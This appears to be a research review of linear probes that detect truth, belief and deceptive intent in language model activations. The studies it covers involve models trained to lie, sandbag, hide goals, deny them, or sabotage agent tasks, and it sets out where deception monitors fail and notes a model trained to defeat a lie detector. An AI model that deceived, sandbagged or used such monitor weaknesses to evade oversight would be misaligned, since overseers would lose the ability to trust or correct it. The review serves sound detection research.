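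These percentages are ratios, which makes them look more impressive than they are. If the best probe for a dataset is 62% accurate, guessing between two answers is 50% accurate and already "recovers" 81% of the best probe's accuracy. The author considered the reference accuracies sensible but did not report them. The report also used questions with tempting false answers to check whether the probes detected only likely text. It concluded that 94.6% of the probes that generalized well detected something more.

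Use is the hardest criterion to test, because a model's beliefs influence its behavior only in combination with other things, such as its goals. More accurate beliefs would help a model either inform people or deceive them, but the outputs would be very different. Marks and Tegmark showed that editing activations can change whether a model labels a statement true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more indirect test, in which a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" should make the model choose the newspaper. An effect like this on practical choices would be much better evidence of belief than a change in the model's label from "true" to "false".

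### Knowledge as reliable information

Murray Shanahan accepts that language models store knowledge as an encyclopedia does but denies that they literally believe it, because they only predict which words follow others. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. Whether language models do the same is largely an empirical question.

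Stored knowledge may be enough for someone who wants to check a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues take this view, despite their criticism of CCS. They care that something in a model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions, whether or not it counts as belief. On this view, a probe has to keep giving the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, so that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The errors were not simply the opposite of the right answers. In addition problems, for example, models given a "Bob" prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

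In their main test, Mallen and Belrose trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The best probe, which used the difference between class averages, had an average AUROC of 0.72. The models' own answers scored 0.59 on those questions and 0.80 on hard questions with Alice in the prompt. The probes therefore recovered part of the models' ability to answer correctly, in contexts where the models had learned to answer wrongly.

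The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Best probe on Bob's hard questions | Model's output on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Multiplication | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sentence implication | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Capitals | 0.72 | 0.86 |

On capitals, trusting the probe would have given worse results than trusting the model's output. Mallen and Belrose argue that an imperfect probe can still be useful if its errors differ from those of other sources of information. CCS averaged 0.66 when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 0.61 when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones it was meant to help with.

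Middle layers represented the right answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. This is good evidence that fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers can leave the right ones readable from its activations. The transfer tests involved no interventions, so they do not show that the models used the right answer when they answered as Bob.

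### Answers that models hold but do not give

Researchers trained the models in the Bob experiment to answer wrongly, whereas Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for unstated knowledge in ordinary chat models. They used short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, each followed by a yes-no question about cause and effect. They trained a linear probe on stories that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to 80 that do not. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate on all eight models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right only 35–52.5% of the time.

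Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but default to the common-sense answer in their output. The scores don't quite fit this explanation. The common-sense answer is wrong on all of these items, so a model that always gave it would score 0%. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the items, so a model that always said "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the reported range. Some of the models may simply have tended to give the same answer to every item.

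Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between two arrows, labeled A and B, that showed the direction of cause and effect. The model could therefore use the information to answer when asked in a suitable format, which is stronger evidence of knowledge than the probe's accuracy.

The interventions were less conclusive. Ding and Zhang removed the directions along which activations differed most between a question and its reversed version ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"). This eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But erasing the main differences between two activations should make the outputs more alike regardless of what those differences encode. Moving activations along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.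 Copying the whole activation from another item at layer 27 corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but an activation that late may already contain the other item's answer.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that question format confounds their main comparison, and rely on more controlled items to show that the probe detects causal direction. But the models' stated answers were also correct on those items, so there was no unstated knowledge to find. Probes also transferred poorly between five wordings of the question, averaging 67% accuracy.

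*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way for auditors to read knowledge that a model has learned to conceal. The paper also describes a model trained to defeat this method, and therefore recommends combining the method with other checks.

### One probe with two names

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training data can make a truth probe score far below chance even if the truth remains perfectly decodable. Such a score therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped representing the truth.

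In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. The prompt also sets a code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting which letter comes next.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. For an ally, the true bit and the answer the prompt calls for are always the same:

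| Secret bit | User | Truth label | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would receive the same activations and labels, so training would give them the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two sum to 1, if ties count as half. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two trials where the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two trials where it is 0. The trial with bit 1 has the higher score in only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples swap, so the AUROC is 0.75. A truth probe with an AUROC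 of 0.01 is therefore a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.99.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. At the last layer, truth probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the truth, and the first probes' low score did not mean that the model was hiding it.

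The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probes, and Jayabahu did not test them with equal amounts. Truth is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe can't compute it from those two features alone. Unlike the ally-only probes, the mixed probes therefore needed a direction for truth itself or for the combination of the two features.

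Aliasing makes the probe's meaning ambiguous but does not determine what it detects. In two other models that always gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Small changes in the prompt can also change the result. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new ally-only probe for each. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a separate reference prompt scored at least 0.875 on every variant. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

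Because the prompt states the secret bit, the mixed probe might only be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so they were not detecting a simple copy. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals in this version.

Decoding the truth also did not show that the model used it. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In a version of Gemma that followed instructions to deceive, the ally-only direction changed answers more than the mixed direction, even though it was much worse at detecting truth. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the true bit is linearly recoverable, not that the model believes it.

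### Data that would separate the possible meanings

Aliasing is one case of a wider problem, in which a probe's training data does not separate two things the probe could be detecting. The earlier experiments also had this problem. Mallen and Belrose noted that their training data did not distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model was about to give. Jayabahu cites a similar result by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that training a probe only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on negation. Adding negated statements separated the two.

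In each case, the researcher needs examples on which the competing labels differ:

| What a truth probe may be reading | Examples on which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| The answer the prompt calls for | Prompts that call for a false answer |
| The answer the model will give | Questions the model answers wrongly |
| The word or letter that expresses the answer | Trials with a randomly assigned code |
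| What a character in the prompt thinks | Prompts in which the character is wrong |
| What most people believe | Common misconceptions |
| What the model believes | Questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken |

Including such examples in the test data shows which label the probe follows, and including them in training can make it follow the intended one. For a deceptive model, though, both require correctly labeled examples of deception, which may not be available if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving.

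Belief is the hardest concept to separate from truth, because a researcher needs independent evidence of what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and looked for those beliefs in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Probes that worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models, so Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about beliefs. Cooney also reports that most models previously trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Cooney's test is biased toward beliefs that a model puts into words.

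## What probes show about deceptive intent

A model can say something it believes to be false without trying to deceive anyone, as an actor does on stage. To show that a model intends to deceive, a researcher needs evidence of its aims as well as its beliefs. Many safety researchers hope that probes can help, because a model trying to deceive people would try to make its output look honest, but its activations might still reveal the deception.

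### What deceptive intent requires

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, describe strategic deception as an attempt to give users false beliefs in order to pursue a goal. For a false statement, we can break this down into three conditions:

1. The model represents the statement as false.
2. It aims to make someone believe the statement.
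3. Its output depends on both, so that changing either one would change what the model says.

Suppose a trading assistant falsely tells its manager that it had no inside information. If it represents the denial as false and aims to make the manager believe it, the first two conditions hold. But the third fails if training has made the assistant end every report with the same denial, because it would have written the sentence anyway. A model can also deceive with a true but misleading statement, and the first condition then applies to the impression the statement gives.

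*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) criticizes research that describes AI failures in human terms. It points out that intention is hard to define formally because it involves goals, beliefs and what a system would do in other circumstances. It also notes that the same outward behavior can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play or a trained habit of finishing tasks.

A probe for deception could be reading several things that often accompany it:

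| Response | False statement | Role-play | Instruction to say it | Deception is part of the situation | Aim to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading assistant hides an illegal tip from its manager | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An actor recites a made-up excuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model plays "wrong answers only" | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A character in a story confesses to an earlier lie | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
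| A model misremembers a date | Yes | No | No | No | No |

If the last column always matches one of the others in the training data, the probe may learn either.

Even if a probe classified all five responses correctly, that would not show that the third condition holds. A linear probe can sometimes read combinations of features that a model has no reason to compute, such as Marks's XOR of "Alice" and "not". It might likewise combine "this statement is false" with "the listener doesn't know that", even if the model doesn't use the combination. To test the third condition, a researcher would have to edit the model's representation of its aim and check whether the model then told the truth.

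### A probe trained on true statements

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in four steps:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person who is making statements about the world.
2. Insert the same true statement as its response in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on Earth.
3. Save the activations after layer 22 of 80 for every token of the statement except the last five. At that point the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.
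4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

The researchers scored each new response by averaging the probe's output over all its tokens. The training data contained no deception, since every statement was true and the model had written none of them. The researchers hoped the two instructions would create different intentions about how to finish the sentence. But the instructions also differ in their wording and in the character they ask for, and a probe could detect either of those differences instead.

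They tested the probe on responses that Llama wrote itself. The table leaves out responses that they labeled ambiguous:

| Test | Situation | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Llama plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | Llama has traded on an illegal tip and reports to its manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
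| Insider trading, confirmation | The manager asks whether it knew in advance | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Llama has instructions to fail questions about dangerous science | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of Llama's responses to everyday requests. At this threshold, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

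These are strong results for a probe trained on such simple data, but some of the tests are easier than they look. In the sandbagging test, the deceptive responses answered questions about dangerous science and the honest ones mostly answered ordinary questions, so a probe for dangerous topics might also have scored well. The AUROC for the confirmation test was calculated from only 24 honest responses. Leaving out ambiguous responses also raised the scores. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues labeled each ambiguous response as either honest or deceptive, the AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.913 for role-playing and from 0.999 to 0.978 for the trading report.

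Honest responses in the test scenarios scored much higher than ordinary responses and often exceeded the threshold. The researchers think the probe partly detects whether a situation involves deception, or whether deception would be advantageous. On a second set of role-playing prompts, honest responses scored higher when the prompt gave a reason to lie. The researchers also trained a probe on the Roleplaying responses, where a reason to lie was always present. This probe was much worse at separating deceptive responses from ordinary ones, as one would expect if some of the main probe's detections came from recognizing the situation.

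Individual errors fit the same explanation. The probe gave one of its highest scores to an honest role-play response in which an employee admits to having exaggerated their part in a project. Among nearly 10,000 ordinary responses, the two that scored highest were replies to requests for incorrect text, such as editing a word wrongly.

The detection rate also fell to nearly zero on both insider trading tests when the probe was moved two layers later, although the probe could still separate honest from deceptive responses reasonably well. Llama's deception was usually blatant, and GPT-4o did about as well as the probe just by reading the transcripts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defense.

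The main results exclude a fifth test because its correct labels were uncertain. In this test, an auditor asked Llama whether it had done anything questionable, and about half the time Llama did not mention having mass-produced favorable comments about a colleague's research. With these omissions labeled as deception, the probe's AUROC was 0.872. But Llama's written reasoning suggested that it had not realized the task was questionable, so even a perfect detector of intent might have scored badly on these labels.

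### False statements that nobody is meant to believe

Gupta and colleagues tested two of these probes (the main one and the one trained on the Roleplaying responses) on responses with no intent to mislead. In some, Llama completed a sentence sarcastically or played "wrong answers only". In others, it took a fabricated excuse from the original Roleplaying data and recited it as an actor, translated it into Spanish or paraphrased it.

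Both probes flagged 87–100% of the responses as deceptive when Llama was sarcastic, gave wrong answers as a game, answered counterfactual prompts or recited a line. They flagged fewer than 36% when Llama translated or paraphrased a lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When Llama spoke as a medieval peasant, the Roleplaying probe flagged 96% of the responses and the main probe flagged 4%.

Both probes responded to sarcasm and recital, which do not aim to mislead. This is good evidence that neither probe isolates that aim. The probes do not simply respond to false text either, since they mostly failed to flag the same lies in translation. They may detect when the model deliberately speaks falsely, in its own voice or a character's. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to other probes.

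In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of role-play. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then applied eight linear probes from earlier work.

At first, the character's prompt always accompanied the false answer, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also inserted the true answer after the character's prompt. Many probes then failed to tell the true answers from the false ones.

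To find out what the probes were reading, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **A character's belief:** The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but does not ask the model to say so.
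- **Obedience:** The prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer follows this format, and the right one doesn't.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three and did best overall. Better training data can therefore remove at least the confounds that researchers have identified, so the failures were not inherent to linear probes.

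The two studies disagree about what a lie detector should flag. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest, so they would treat an alarm as an error. Von Klinski and colleagues would flag a medieval physician's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same misinformation whatever the model's motive. A probe that did well by their standard would be useful for detecting statements the model could have known to be false, but it would not detect intent.

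### Different probes for different lies

Deception might also be too varied for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

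They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure. The original instructions scored 0.374 there, which is worse than chance, and the instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. On a sandbagging test, the original instructions scored 0.518, although the same method had reached 0.983 on the much larger Llama model.

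The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. But the probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets, one for each type of deception, the probe matched to that type beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases.

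Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes detect intent. Their evidence is that the instructions, which affect what the model is trying to do, mattered far more than the statements, which affect only what it talks about. However, a probe that detected the wording of the instruction, or the character it describes, would be just as sensitive to the choice of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues also suggest that their "overt lie" probe may do well because it tracks whether statements are correct. If so, its success is not evidence that it detects intent.

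In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on three types of lie (fabrication, omission and exaggeration) and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. No single type was the best training data in every test, and training on all three together was never best. In one part of the benchmark, models deny knowing how to do something hazardous. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, all six kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.12–0.19 on these denials, while probes trained on part of the same dataset reached 0.94–0.95.

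Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. They may be right, but a probe can also score far below chance because it accurately tracks a different label, as with Jayabahu's probes. Here the lie resembles a refusal to help with something dangerous, while the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge, so a probe that gave harmful content higher scores would rank the honest answers as more deceptive. The reversal was also much weaker in Gemma-2-27B, where the same kinds of probe scored 0.35–0.54.

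Activations may contain the information a probe needs to transfer to new data even when the probe fails to use it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the Roleplaying data and tested them on the other three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They restricted each probe to a few principal components of the training activations, chosen in one of two ways. The first method used labeled examples from the new dataset to pick the components that helped most. The second used no such examples and instead had a language model compare the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe how they differed, and rate how well the difference should carry over to other situations.

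| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13–14 components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ordinary probe had transferred poorly because it relied on the wrong directions, even though its training data contained better ones. Choosing components by the size of the original probe's weights did not help. Choosing them by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging, where the situation differed most from the training data. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any components while the model was running, so their results don't show whether the model uses them.

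### Knowing falsehoods and sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results so far. It avoids defining intent by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. The dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the labels are easy to check without knowing anything about the model.

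The probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question. For example, the researchers add "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer "Yes", then do the same with "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, which removes much of the topic's influence.

Only one of the four probe types was linear. It averaged logistic regressions at six layers. The others could combine features nonlinearly, and two also combined information across layers and tokens. The most powerful type was a small transformer.

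One test used agents that carry out long computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden task, and the probes had to identify the steps that served it. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 on another, BashArena. The best language-model monitors, which read transcripts of the agents' actions, reached 0.977 and 0.976. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25–28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the language-model monitor Kimi K3.

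A probe could not succeed just by detecting the secret instructions, because steps taken before the sabotage began counted as negative examples. However, the comparison with text monitors was uneven because the monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the agent's activations presumably reflected the instructions it was following. The agents were also told to commit sabotage, so the test does not show how the probes would respond to a model that developed such a plan on its own.

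The linear probes did nearly as well as the others on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two types that read across layers and tokens scored 0.98.

Other tests used lies that a transcript alone can't reveal. In one, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. In another, eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The AUROC measured how well the probes separated each model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have. It was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

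Seven of these models came from Cooney's experiments, where earlier detectors had done badly. Larger and more varied training data therefore overcame much of what had seemed to be a general limitation of probes. But Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well with a simpler method, which compared the probability the model assigned to an admission with the probability it assigned to a denial. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the most powerful probe.

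One of the eight models had a hidden goal of steering questions about renting computers toward a fictional company, but only when its prompt described the user as a business customer. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe is working as intended, but an auditor posing as a free user would learn nothing about the goal.

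They explain the lowest score in a similar way. The model had learned to underperform at mathematics and, when asked, may not have believed that it had this goal. After they added an example of the behavior to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, though the example also gives the probe new evidence that the model's denial is false.

These results bear mainly on the first condition for deceptive intent. A model that denies a goal it represents itself as having knowingly says something false, but it may be repeating a denial it learned in training without trying to influence what the listener believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not try to detect deceptive intent or true but misleading statements.

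### Detection without explanation

A monitor can predict deception from anything that reliably accompanies it, so it may not need to detect intent itself. Suppose a model forms a plan to deceive at layer 20, and the computation leaves a trace in the residual stream that no later layer reads. Removing the trace would not change the model's behavior, so a probe that reads it would fail the necessity check described earlier, but the probe would still raise a correct alarm every time. Gupta and colleagues similarly concede that a feature may be useful for detection even if steering the model with it fails.

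Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, separate detection from intent completely. They label an agent's report as deceptive by comparing it with a record of what the agent saw and did, without judging its motives. Their probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the agent's transcript. The probes therefore can't be detecting the agent's internal state, but a warning from them could still help someone who depends on the report.

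Imperfect probes can also be useful if people treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Suppose that 100 out of a million responses are deceptive, and that a probe catches 96% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. About 10,100 responses would trigger alarms, and only 96 of those would be deceptive. An alarm alone would therefore be very weak evidence of deception, but reviewers could find almost all the deceptive responses by reading about 1% of the total. Probes also take much less compute to run than a second language model that reads every transcript.

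This defense assumes that the probe's error rates will be the same in use as they were in testing. Gerard Boxo, a researcher who has worked on deception probes, argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that not understanding the model becomes a problem again at this point. Someone who doesn't know why a probe works can't predict when it will stop working, and has to establish its reliability by testing. Boxo sees three difficulties with such tests for deception, and the experiments above contain an example of each.

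Whether a response should be labeled deceptive may depend on the internal state that the probe is supposed to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could not score their audit test because they did not know whether Llama was deceiving the auditor or had failed to notice a problem.

Researchers usually have to make a model deceive to test a probe, and the probe may detect the method they used. The training pairs and the sandbagging test both contained an instruction to lie. The probe trained on the Roleplaying responses, which involved reasons to lie rather than direct orders, did much worse on sandbagging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that this difference may be one reason.

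Models trained to misbehave for research present a third difficulty. Researchers have to show that such a model behaves as intended for the intended reason, which can be hard. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, needed several further investigations to argue that the denials of the model trained to underperform at mathematics might not be lies. Researchers also need scores from harmless models for comparison, but the trained models may write in a different style or at a different length, which a probe could pick up.

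Further training can also change what a probe measures, so a probe that passed its tests on one version of a model needs new tests on the next.

Boxo considers probes reasonable for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, because people can check the alarms by reading the text. He also allows that extensive tests of behavior may eventually be good enough for deception. Monitors that read transcripts need accurate labels too, but a reviewer can compare their alarms with the text. The reviewer may have nothing to compare a probe's alarm with when the flagged response looks honest.

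Knowing how a probe works would help researchers decide which inputs to test it on. For example, if they knew that a probe detected a trace of planning that the model doesn't use, they could check whether it misses deception that requires no planning. They would still need to run such tests, because a mechanism found on one set of inputs may be absent on others.
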